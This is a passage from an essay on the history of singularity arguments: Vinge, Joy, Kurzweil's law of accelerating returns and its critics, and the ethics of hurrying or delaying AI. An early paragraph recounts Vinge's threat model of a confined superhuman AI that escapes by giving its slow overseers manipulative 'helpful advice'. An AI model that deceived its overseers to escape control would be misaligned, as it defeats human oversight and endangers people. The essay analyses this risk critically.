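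Vinge's text suggests a reply. He wrote about the competitive advantage of *every* advance in automation, and most such advances are useful and easy to control. He also expected the decisive advance to surprise even the researchers who made it, and imagined them protesting that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". Rivals could therefore take a series of profitable and individually sensible steps without knowing which one would end their control. This is a better argument than the claim that people will knowingly race to build their own replacement. It also makes a different remedy important, which is a way to tell when the dangerous step is near.

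Vinge also used competition to argue against the hope that superhuman machines could be built safely. The engineer Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, had proposed confining them or giving them rules. Vinge answered the first proposal by asking readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters, and sooner or later the prisoner would think of "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom. Rules built into the machine's mind might work better, but he thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous model.

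### How much freedom is left

Vinge argued that nobody can prevent the singularity, but added that people still have "the freedom to establish initial conditions". He compared it to an avalanche, since small things set off even the largest one. He thought people could try to start the singularity in a less harmful way, though he admitted that it might not be clear how.

The two claims don't strictly contradict each other, because people who can't prevent an event may still influence when and how it happens. But Vinge's own argument about rules leaves little room for such influence. If competition favors the most capable machine regardless of safety, it will also override any nudge that puts the person making it at a disadvantage. That leaves only choices that sacrifice little competitive advantage, or that people make before the race becomes intense. Vinge sounded even more doubtful in his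 interview with *Wired*, archived by Elon University, where he said that "human intervention has become a weaker and weaker constraint" on technology.

To nudge the outcome, Vinge favoured intelligence amplification, which means using computers to make people cleverer instead of replacing them. He thought this would probably be easier than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. It would also let people become their own successors. His suggestions included better decision-support systems, computer access away from the desk, direct links to the nervous system for people with artificial limbs, and chess tournaments open to human-computer teams.

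In 1998 Garry Kasparov organised a chess match in which each player used a computer, and for some years a strong player with a computer could beat a computer alone. Chess programs have since improved so much that a human partner adds little. The same may happen in other work, and where it does, a competitor that keeps a human in the team on principle will lose to one that uses the computer alone.

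Vinge had hoped that amplification would be clearly safer, but he reported that it wasn't. An informal reviewer told him that amplifying individuals would create a rather sinister elite. People have also evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind designed from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human one. He wasn't sure that the enhanced person would survive in any meaningful sense. He told Kevin Kelly in Wired's *Singular Visionary* that someone who had grown a million times bigger would resemble their old self about as much as an adult resembles a zygote.

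### Technologies that people gave up, and some they didn't

Vinge offered no historical evidence that bans fail. His one example of a ban, on machines in the likeness of a human mind, came from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. Real bans have had mixed results, depending largely on what a country or a scientist stood to gain.

Biological weapons come closest to what Vinge predicted. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbade its members to develop or stockpile such weapons but did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged only in 1992. The ban did leave the weapons to someone else. Yet the United States had given them up before the treaty existed, without waiting for inspections,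 and lost very little because it had nuclear weapons and biological weapons are hard to aim.

Countries also gave up little by forbidding human cloning. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries outlawed the cloning of babies, and nobody has since produced convincing evidence of a cloned child. The procedure is dangerous, and a cloned baby gives its makers no power over anyone else. Good verification can't be the explanation, because a small clinic could attempt cloning in secret. Gene editing shows that a norm of this sort can survive a violation by one laboratory. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, despite a broad scientific consensus against doing so. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and other laboratories did not rush to copy him.

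Recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, had much greater potential. In 1974 a group of leading biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments until they understood the risks. Their colleagues complied, and in February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with safety rules. American authorities later relaxed these rules as the fears faded. The pause worked because the field was small and its members knew one another. But it lasted only months and was meant to let the work go ahead more safely. Nobody gave up the technology, and bacteria were making human insulin before the end of the decade.

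Nuclear weapons are the strongest evidence against Vinge's argument, because they confer an enormous advantage and most states have still gone without them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. South Africa built six and dismantled them. Guarantees from powerful allies made it safer to go without the weapons, and inspectors could watch for the large plants and unusual materials that a bomb requires. The ban on further spread has also failed several times. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, left it in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. The states that had the largest arsenals when the treaty was signed never gave them up.

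These cases refute the claim that nobody will ever accept the disadvantages of abstaining, but they don't show that a ban on advanced AI would hold. Automation brings benefits at every step, in peacetime and in almost every industry, to a greater extent than any of the four technologies did. Advanced AI does resemble nuclear weapons in a way that would help enforce a ban, because training the most capable systems takes large numbers of specialised chips that are hard to hide. That may change if better algorithms let people train such systems with far fewer chips. Even so, Vinge concedes with the phrase "get them first" that a ban can change who builds something and when. He gives no reason to think delay impossible, and a delay of twenty years is worth having if people use it to make the technology safer.

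### Joy's relinquishment and Kurzweil's reply

The best-known call to test this in practice came from Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the large computer maker Sun Microsystems. In 1998 he ran into Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar and heard him predict that people would merge with robots. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) were more dangerous than the weapons of the twentieth century. His first reason was that, unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a robot or an engineered organism that can copy itself may quickly get out of control. Nuclear weapons also required rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas individuals would need only the right knowledge to cause mass destruction with the new technologies.

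He concluded that "the only realistic alternative" was relinquishment, the decision not to develop a technology judged too dangerous, according to a press report kept by the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy in the United States. He thought physicists had faced a similar choice over the atomic bomb and had not done well.

If knowledge alone is enough to create the danger, as Joy argued, his remedy of relinquishment is harder to carry out, because inspectors have no large plant to look for. Max More, a philosopher and a leading Extropian, made this argument in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*. The world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and relatively easy to detect, so he saw no way to stop every company, government and hidden group from working on Joy's three technologies. He called voluntary relinquishment a utopian fantasy and thought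 that enforcing it would create a dystopia. More was too quick to treat nuclear weapons as a simple case of failure, since they spread much more slowly than people had feared. His worry about enforcement is harder to dismiss, because policing knowledge means watching everyone who might have it.

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, accepted most of Joy's premises. He had often defended Joy against critics who thought such technologies impossible, and he expected that an ordinary biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. But he objected to giving up whole fields. Nanotechnology, for instance, resulted from a trend towards miniaturisation across all technology, and countless separate projects were pursuing it. He argued that abandoning it would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly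 on deadly expertise. It would also mean losing cures for diseases, and Kurzweil called it "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". He used the same words in MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*.

The claim that stopping would be economic suicide assumes that a country's competitors would carry on. It is much weaker against an agreement that binds them all, so, like Vinge's argument, it depends on doubt that compliance could be verified.

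Kurzweil did favour what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. One of his examples was a proposal by Drexler's Foresight Institute that nanotechnologists should not build physical devices able to copy themselves in a natural environment. Another was a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, in which a self-copying device would have to get its copying instructions from a secure central server. If competitors would respect these limits but ignore a wider ban, the likely reason is that they would give up little. A manufacturer could still have machines that make machines, just not in the wild. In the historical cases too, people most readily gave up things they could do without.

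Kurzweil relied on regulators, police surveillance and technical defences to deal with the remaining dangers, and he was reassured by the history of computer viruses. People had once feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but he estimated the damage at much less than a tenth of one per cent of the networks' benefit. He admitted that computer viruses don't kill people but thought this strengthened his case, because a lethal threat would provoke a far more intense response. The comparison is weaker than he allowed, because people defending against an engineered plague would have fewer chances to learn from successful attacks than those defending against computer viruses, and they would have no equivalent of restoring a damaged machine from a backup.

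### The part that belief plays

Fisher and Severini place Vinge at the head of a camp they call transformationalists, who expect AI to change society profoundly. Strong transformationalists think this change is inevitable, while weak ones think it's only likely. Fisher and Severini's example of a weak transformationalist is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who said the arrival of "posthumanity" depended on technological development continuing and superintelligence being feasible. He thought both conditions would probably hold but that nobody could guarantee either. The opposing camp consists of weak sceptics, who also make long-range forecasts but expect growth to level off, and strong sceptics, who doubt that anyone can usefully make such forecasts.

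Classifying Vinge as a strong transformationalist needs a qualification. He wrote that the singularity would happen *if* it could, and he thought it might be impossible. He was certain, however, that people would not choose to stop. He was no more confident than Bostrom that the singularity was feasible, and the odds he gave in 1998 were arguably more cautious.

Fisher and Severini also doubt that the weak position is as independent of singularity thinking as it looks. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom set aside Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and took his dates from expert surveys. But people who already take AGI seriously are more likely to answer a survey about it. In the more recent survey, 31% of those asked replied, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the survey's creators. The probabilities may partly reflect how far singularity thinking had spread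 among the people surveyed.

Their most useful addition concerns competition itself. The philosopher David Chalmers had described two mechanisms in singularity thinking, an intelligence explosion and a "speed explosion", in which faster machines produce still faster ones. Fisher and Severini add a third, the "competition explosion", a race to be first that, in their view, belief in AGI feeds. (Whether such a prediction can truly fulfil itself is a further question.)

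This changes Vinge's argument more than they acknowledge. In his version, automation brings a real advantage at every step, so doubts about superintelligence would not slow anyone down much. They make the race depend on confidence about superintelligence, which doubt could weaken, and they hope that admitting how little anyone knows will give governments more room to act.

The history of the atomic bomb lends support to both. Fear of a German bomb was a major reason the United States started its project in the Second World War, but by 1942 the German army had concluded that it couldn't build one in time to affect the war. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the laboratory where scientists designed the American bomb, after he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, and the work continued after Germany surrendered.

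## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Vinge took his dates from a hardware trend and assumed that it would last. Ray Kurzweil offered a reason why such trends last, and he extended it from computers to the whole history of life. His law of accelerating returns holds that technological progress grows exponentially because each advance helps produce the next. He used the law to derive the best-known date for the singularity, 2045.

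Kurzweil came to the subject as an inventor with products to sell. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he says he began studying the pace of technology because many firms fail through bad timing, even when they build exactly what they intended.

### From S-curves to exponential growth

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that technological progress speeds itself up. People use their best tools to make the next ones, so better tools arrive sooner. A technology that becomes more cost-effective also attracts more investment, which speeds up its development further. Kurzweil therefore expects the growth rate itself to grow, and calls this "double" exponential growth.

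In Kurzweil's account, each technology follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a levelling off as the method exhausts its potential. He argues that people then switch to a new method, a change he calls a paradigm shift, and that overall growth continues up a steeper curve.

Whether a chain of S-curves adds up to an exponential depends on the size of the steps. If each new kind of computer multiplies speed by 1,000 over twenty years before it levels off, performance grows a thousandfold every twenty years for as long as new kinds keep coming. If the successive gains are 1,000, 100, 10 and 3, the chain levels off too. The law holds only if each new method brings at least as large a gain as the one it replaces and is ready by the time the old one levels off.

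Kurzweil's main evidence that this happens is a chart of 49 calculators and computers spanning the twentieth century. It plots how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The machines used five kinds of hardware in turn: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the two-year doubling of chip density, describes only integrated circuits. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

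This is the best part of his case. The trend began decades before there was a chip industry, so it can't all be explained as a target the industry set itself, which is how some people explain Moore's law. Still, the chart shows only four changes from one technology to the next, all in one field. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) conceded that anyone who extends such a curve has to check that suitable successors exist and won't reach limits of their own. The forecast then depends on engineering judgements about particular technologies, which can be wrong. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over, with carbon nanotubes as a leading candidate. Manufacturers now stack memory chips in layers, but they still make them of silicon.

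The essay also contains a small mathematical model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Together these give

dW/dt = cW

Apart from the constant c, this is the equation used above for Good's intelligence explosion, with k set at 1, so growth is exponential. If spending on computers also rises exponentially, growth becomes double exponential. (The formula he prints for this case simplifies to an exponential of time squared, which is slower, but his assumptions do lead to the result he wanted.)

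The conclusion depends little on the first assumption. The second, that knowledge grows in step with computing power, already assumes the conclusion because it fixes the strength of the feedback in advance, no matter how hard new ideas become to find.

### All of history on one curve

Kurzweil regards technology as the continuation of biological evolution, because both use the products of one stage to create the next. By his account, the first cells took billions of years to appear, the major changes of the Cambrian explosion tens of millions, *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands, and the earliest tools tens of thousands. By 1000 AD a fundamental change in technology took a century or two, and by 2001 only a few years. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* divides this progression into six epochs, beginning with physics and chemistry and ending with one in which human-machine intelligence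 spreads out and "the universe wakes up".

An early chart in the book shows the major turning points of this history getting closer together towards the present. The data came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster who became one of Kurzweil's most persistent critics. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) acknowledges that the data were rough. He had combined fifteen lists of milestones, only twelve of them independent. One had no dates, so he supplied them, another consisted of his own guesses, and a third was a biology professor's assignment for a class. From 302 entries he extracted 28 clusters, one of which combines modern physics, radio, electricity, the car and the aeroplane into a single milestone.

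Modis assumed that all the milestones were equally important and measured the change each one brought by dividing a constant by the time to the next. Milestones that lie closer together therefore count as faster change, so the result depends on which events people choose. People remember recent events better. Suppose that historians name three turning points from between 10 and 100 years ago, three from between 100 and 1,000 years ago, and so on back to the Big Bang. The gaps will shrink towards the present whenever the historians live, so scholars with the same habit in 1500 would have found change accelerating towards 1500. Modis himself raised the possibility of this bias after someone told him that Facebook belonged on the list.

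He also tried fitting an exponential to the milestones. It predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with infinite change by about 2023. An S-curve fitted the same data slightly better and put the next milestone in 2033. When a blogger extended the milestone chart, Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid" and said that the chart's only purpose was to show that there had been acceleration. The cosmic history is therefore no evidence for the date of 2045. It supports only the idea that acceleration is the normal course of things, and only if the milestones were chosen fairly.

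### Twenty thousand years in a century

The essay's most quoted claim is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, at the rate of the year 2000. It comes from Kurzweil's estimate that the rate doubles every decade. If the rate in 2000 is 1, it reaches 2 in 2010, 4 in 2020 and 1,024 in 2100. The total depends on whether one counts each decade at the rate it ends with or lets the rate rise continuously:

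| Decade | Years of progress, at closing rate | Years of progress, continuous growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2000s | 20 | 14 |
| 2010s | 40 | 29 |
| 2020s | 80 | 58 |
| 2090s | 10,240 | 7,387 |
| Whole century | 20,460 | about 14,800 |

Kurzweil seems to have applied each decade's closing rate to the whole decade. He also says that a century of progress will take only 25 calendar years, and this method gives that figure: 20 years' worth of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second and another 40 in the next five years. With continuous growth, it would take about 30 years.

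The last decade accounts for half of either total, 20,460 or 14,800, so it matters more than the difference between them. If the rate stopped doubling in 2050 and stayed at 32 times that of 2000, the century would bring about 2,200 years of progress.

Nobody can measure a year of progress, but Kurzweil's claim can still be compared with experience. He equated the twentieth century with about 25 years of progress at the rate of 2000. If the next 100 years of progress at that rate took 25 calendar years, the world has changed about four times as much since 2001 as it did between 1900 and 2000, when most people in rich countries acquired electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers. Few people would agree that it has changed that much. American income per person, an imperfect measure of technology, rose about sevenfold in the twentieth century and has risen by about 40% since.

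### What 2029 and 2045 mean

Kurzweil expects a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, which means that a human judge conversing with it in writing can't tell it from a person. He takes this as the sign of human-level intelligence. He has never thought that fast hardware would be enough, and he expected the software to come largely from scanning the brain and copying how its regions work.

Kurzweil predicts that the singularity will come in 2045. He calculates that the computing power people add in a year will by then be a billion times that of all the human brains alive in 2005, and will cost about a trillion dollars. He expects that most thinking will be nonbiological and that people will have merged with the machines that do it.

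An exponential curve has no point where growth suddenly takes off, in 2045 or any other year, although *The Singularity Is Near* describes a "knee of the curve" after which growth becomes explosive. If a quantity doubles every year, it grows by a factor of 1,024 every ten years, and a graph of one decade is identical to a graph of the next except for the numbers on the axes. Where the curve appears to bend depends on the vertical scale. The writer Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, made this objection in The Technium, his online book in progress, where he argued that the take-off always seems about to happen to anyone on an exponential curve.

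In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil agreed with the mathematics, writing that "an exponential looks the same everywhere" and that the singularity is not a discrete event. But he argued that growth has different consequences at different points on the curve. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 machines to 80,000 in a few years, only a few thousand scientists cared, whereas the growth from 10 million to 80 million a decade later changed ordinary life.

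Kurzweil's singularity is a threshold of computing power that somebody has to choose, and his 2001 essay gives several candidates. On its curve, $1,000 buys the power of one human brain in 2023 and of the whole human race in 2049, while one cent buys the same two amounts in 2037 and 2059. The precise date of 2045 comes from choosing a round number, a billionfold superiority over human brains. If computing power doubles every year, choosing a millionfold superiority instead brings the singularity forward by ten years.

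### Modis and the S-curve

Modis (2011) argues in *There Will Be No Singularity* that every exponential in the real world is the early part of an S-curve. He considers this the most fundamental objection. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply exponentially until grass runs short. He thinks the same applies to the chain of S-curves that Kurzweil relies on. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four bursts over three centuries, which together form one large S-curve that ended when there were none left to find.

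The difficulty is knowing where the ceiling is. Modis uses the simplest S-curve, the logistic, in which growth is proportional both to the level already reached and to the distance still to go. Let M be the ceiling, a the steepness and t₀ the midpoint. The logistic curve X and the exponential E that it matches at the start are

X = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

E = M × e^(a(t − t₀))

Dividing the first by the second gives X/E = 1 − X/M. The logistic therefore falls below its exponential by the fraction of the ceiling that it has reached. When growth has reached 1% of the ceiling, the logistic is 1% below the exponential, and at 13% it is 13% below. (Modis calls this a 15% difference because he measures the gap against the lower curve.) Figures for computers of the same year can easily vary by a factor of two, and with that much scatter, a ceiling can't be seen in a chart until growth is about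 halfway to it.

Early data therefore can't settle the dispute. A good exponential fit shows only that any ceiling is still some way above the present level, and it could be seven times higher or a trillion times. Modis narrows the range with a second argument, that a process can't seriously affect society until it has reached about 10% of its final size, just as a rabbit can still eat a seedling that is below 10% of its full height. He infers that anything already transforming the world can grow at most fourteenfold from here. But the influence of computers depends on what they can do, and nobody can work out from their present abilities how much further they could improve.

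In a reply at the end of Modis's chapter, Kurzweil protests that he had already made the point about S-curves himself, in almost the same words. He says the law concerns the price and performance of information technology across successive methods, so many of Modis's examples, such as car accidents, AIDS cases and American GDP, have nothing to do with it. From the physics of computation, he estimates that there is room for a further improvement by a factor of several trillion. He also counts better software, and cites a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000.

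The reply answers several of the examples, but it greatly narrows the law's scope. In 2001 Kurzweil had applied the law to "all of technology, indeed to any true evolutionary process". A law about the price of computing doesn't cover the Cambrian explosion, and it can't support a claim that progress in general will speed up a thousandfold.

In a shorter comment on the same chapter, Vinge asked how much computation and software superhuman intelligence needs, and whether progress will get that far. This was a better question than either of them had asked, because a singularity could still happen in 2045 even if the curve levels off in 2070.

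Since 2012, growth has passed several of the ceilings Modis predicted. He wrote that internet use had already stopped at 72% of Americans, would not rise much above 67% in the European Union, and would reach 33% in the rest of the world within ten years. He allowed for another wave of growth later, once poorer countries had the infrastructure. By 2022 more than nine in ten Americans and Europeans were online, as was well over half of everyone else. He also expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to grow less than eightfold before levelling off. Intel's Poulson chip, his latest data point, had 3.1 billion, and Apple's M1 Max had 57 billion nine years later. He presented American oil production as a textbook S-curve, but shale drilling then took output to record levels. The oil industry had moved to a new method when the old one was running out, as Kurzweil says industries do.

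### Kurzweil's record as a forecaster

Kurzweil has published many dated predictions, which other people can check. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes the world of 2009, 2019 and 2029 in detail. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split the chapter on 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them. They judged 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group of volunteers was harsher, with 30% and 57%. Kurzweil's own counts were 102 correct out of 108 and 127 out of 147.

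Part of the gap comes from how graders split and interpret the predictions. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be used for long journeys but that local roads would still be conventional. One grader marked the first half false and the second half true, which gave Kurzweil a point for saying that most roads would stay the same. The grading also had no baseline, because nobody knows how well an informed person would have predicted without using the law. Armstrong thought that even 30% was far better than chance for such specific predictions, and concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very bad at assessing his own predictions.

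The predictions for 2019 did much worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that a later panel found 24% true or weakly true and 67% false or weakly false, most of them false outright. The 34 volunteers agreed unanimously on only five of the 105 statements. They judged all five false, and all five were about virtual reality or three-dimensional telephone calls. Kurzweil had been even more hopeful in *Accelerating Intelligence*, where he predicted that computers would "disappear" by 2009, with devices in people's glasses and contact lenses writing images directly onto the retina.

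Kurzweil's forecasts are most accurate about raw computing power and what software will be able to do with it, and least accurate about the human body and devices that people have to want to wear. He expected a computer to beat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. He expected supercomputers to match his estimate of the brain's power by 2010, and they did in 2012. In 1999 he thought that life expectancy would exceed one hundred by 2019, but in that year it was under 79 in the United States. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter, recalls his 2009 forecast that people would be rejuvenated to a biological age of forty by 2024, but no treatment that can do this exists.

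Even computing power per dollar, the central curve in Kurzweil's argument, has fallen behind his forecast. In 2025 Nvidia launched its RTX 5090 graphics card at $1,999, or roughly $1,100 in 2001 dollars. It performs about 10¹⁴ ordinary calculations a second, one two-hundredth of the 2 × 10¹⁶ that Kurzweil predicted $1,000 would buy by 2023. Nvidia's advertised figure for the card's lowest-precision arithmetic is about a sixth of his prediction. Measured from his curve's value for 2001, these figures imply a doubling every fifteen to twenty months. The growth has continued for a quarter of a century, which is impressive, but it has not sped up. Under Kurzweil's law, unlike plain exponential growth, the growth rate itself should rise.

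In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. The 2029 date had looked eccentric in 1999, but by 2024 some leaders of AI laboratories were giving dates close to it. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* adds "Sort Of" to its headline, which seems about right. If 2029 proves correct, he will deserve credit for giving the date thirty years ahead, but it will be weaker evidence for his reasoning. Engineers built today's leading systems by training neural networks on enormous amounts of human writing, without first working out how the regions of the brain operate. They also spent vastly more on each system, so falling prices were only one reason for the growth in computing power. The 2045 date is more doubtful because it requires people to merge with their machines, through tiny robots in the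 brain that he expects in the 2030s, and he most often gets this kind of prediction wrong.

Kurzweil remains confident. In a lecture at MIT in October 2025, he complained that people still don't appreciate that progress is accelerating, and he promised incredible breakthroughs over the next two decades.

Kurzweil predicts acceleration and welcomes it, but he doesn't call himself an accelerationist. If his law is right, nobody needs to campaign for faster progress, though Marc Andreessen later cited it in a manifesto that campaigns for exactly that. Kurzweil has also accepted limits on particular technologies, as he did in his argument with Joy, while opposing broad ones. In 2023 he declined to sign an open letter, signed by thousands of people, that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He considered the letter's criterion too vague and thought that those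 who paused might fall far behind those who didn't. He also didn't want to delay research that could help medicine.

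## The argument that delay costs lives

Kurzweil didn't sign the pause letter partly because he didn't want to hold up medical research. Others go further and argue that there is a duty not to delay AI. If superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, they say, people are dying every day for lack of it, and anyone who slows it down shares the blame.

### From believing in the singularity to working for it

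The sense of duty developed among the Extropians. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) defined "extropy" as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement, and Extropians as people who seek to increase it. They hoped science would one day let people live indefinitely, and some wanted to help by doing research or volunteering to test new technology.

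In 1991 an Extropian who went by the name Mark Plus coined the word "singularitarian" for anyone who believes in the concept of a singularity. When Eliezer Yudkowsky later decided to build a movement, he asked Plus for the word and narrowed its meaning to believers who also work to bring the singularity about.

Yudkowsky had got the idea from Vinge. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he recalls borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from a library and reading a sentence about the singularity. He thought that Vinge was right, and then that he had found his life's work. Within months, at seventeen, he wrote an essay called "Staring Into The Singularity". In *Sites*, an email to the Extropians, Yudkowsky (1996) announced that the essay included an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" In a later version, he gave a moral reason for hurrying, which was that 150,000 people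 were dying every day and none of those deaths was necessary.

Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) listed the technologies, resources and actions needed to reach the singularity, and proposed an institution to pursue them. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), he wrote that members of the movement believed the singularity was possible, natural rather than mystical, and good for the world, and believed they should work towards it. The Singularity Institute opened in July 2000. That September he wrote in an email that "we care about the Singularity itself" and that nobody cared what he or Vinge thought unless one of them was right.

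Within about eight months of founding the institute, Yudkowsky had begun to doubt his assumption that a highly intelligent mind would also be benevolent. He turned from building powerful AI quickly to working out how to make it friendly. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, he, Anna Salamon and colleagues described the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. By 2025 Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares were calling for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. The number of people dying each day had hardly changed, and Yudkowsky still expected superintelligence to be possible, but he had changed his mind about what it would do.

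The political scientist Henry Farrell, in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, calls this choice "Vinge's Fork". He argues that both sides of Silicon Valley's main dispute about AI descend from Vinge's 1993 essay. One side thinks uncontrolled AI will crush human civilisation, and the other thinks people enhanced by AI will flourish and spread through the cosmos. Yudkowsky's career is good evidence for Farrell's view, since he switched sides without giving up the idea of the singularity. Farrell thinks both sides are wildly misleading. He compares AI to markets and bureaucracies, which nobody fully understands either, but which people try to moderate and play off against one another.

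### The argument and its missing premise

Written out in full, the argument for hurry has four steps:

1. Superintelligence would end most disease, ageing and poverty.
2. Until it arrives, people will go on dying from them every day.
3. Delaying it therefore causes deaths that an earlier arrival would have prevented.
4. It is wrong to cause preventable deaths, so delay is wrong.

In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", Marc Andreessen wrote that any deceleration of AI would cost lives. He called deaths "a form of murder" if AI could have prevented them but people had stopped that AI from existing.

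Murder normally requires an intention to kill, and somebody who slows AI for fear that it will kill people has the opposite intention. The charge of murder would also apply to Andreessen's own side, because if people who delay a cure are guilty of the deaths that follow, so are people who hurry a dangerous machine. Even if delay isn't murder, it can cost lives, though it can also save them, depending on what is being delayed. In the late 1980s AIDS activists accused American drug regulators of waiting for more data while patients died, and the regulators changed their rules to give people faster access to drugs. But in 1960 and 1961 a reviewer at the same agency, Frances Kelsey, had held up the sedative thalidomide by asking for more data, which spared the United States most of the birth defects that the drug caused in Europe.

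The argument assumes that advanced AI would be no more dangerous if it arrived earlier, and that cures reach the people who need them. Doctors have been able to cure tuberculosis with antibiotics since the 1950s, but it still kills more than a million people a year, mostly in poor countries.

### What a year is worth

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, out of a world population of about 8.3 billion. If superintelligence prevented every death from the day it arrived, getting it a year sooner would save 62 million lives. An extra percentage point of extinction risk would cause 83 million deaths in expectation, because it is a one-in-a-hundred chance of everyone dying. Getting superintelligence a year sooner would therefore offset at most three quarters of a percentage point of extra extinction risk (62/83).

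Put the other way round, a delay that lowers the risk by one point is worth having if it lasts less than about 16 months. The figures change with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Gain from arriving a year sooner | Cost of one point of risk | Break-even, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI prevents all deaths | 62 million lives | 83 million lives | 0.75 |
| AI prevents half of them | 31 million lives | 83 million lives | 0.37 |
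| AI prevents a tenth | 6 million lives | 83 million lives | 0.07 |
| Years of life, ordinary lifespans | 1.2 billion years | 3.3 billion years | 0.37 |
| Years of life, 1,400 years each | 87 billion years | 116 billion years | 0.75 |

Under the fourth row's assumptions, a person saved from death gains 20 more years on average, while the average person alive today would lose 40 in an extinction. Speed is worth less when measured in years of life because most people who die in any year are old. In the last row, AI also stops ageing, so a rescued eighty-year-old gains as much as a child, and the break-even returns to 0.75. Very long lives increase the gain from success and the loss from failure by the same factor, so they don't by themselves justify taking more risk to get AI a year sooner.

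These figures don't settle whether to hurry, because nobody can measure extinction risk to within a percentage point. But many people who work on AI put the total risk at several per cent or more. On their estimates, a year's delay would need to remove only a fraction of that risk to save more lives than would be lost by waiting.

### Counting people who don't exist yet

The table leaves out everyone not yet born, but *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) counts them. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, has about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom explained why this is not an overwhelming argument for speed, though he acknowledged that it looks like one.

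Galaxies last for billions of years. If people could enjoy them for one billion years, starting a year late would lose a billionth of the total, but a one-point fall in the chance of ever starting would lose a hundredth, which is as much as ten million years. Any delay that people could realistically cause would be measured in years or decades. Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian who counts future people should put safety far ahead of speed, and that lowering existential risk by one point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. (An existential risk is one that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently ruin its prospects.)

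Reducing the risk by one percentage point therefore justifies a delay of either 16 months or ten million years, depending almost entirely on whether people alive today have obligations to people who may never exist. Philosophers have disagreed about this for decades.

The figure of ten million years also depends on humanity being safe while it waits. If war, engineered plagues and other dangers carried a 0.1% chance of extinction every year, ten years of waiting would cancel out the one-percentage-point reduction in risk gained by the delay. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which Damon Binder published on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021, weighs these background dangers against the danger of launching AI. Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent. He found that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept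 even more risk, because waiting uses up the rest of their lives.

### Bostrom's case for speed in 2026

Bostrom noted in 2003 that people who care only about those now living should give more weight to speed, and in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he worked out how much. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation, and rejects the comparison of AI development with Russian roulette. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

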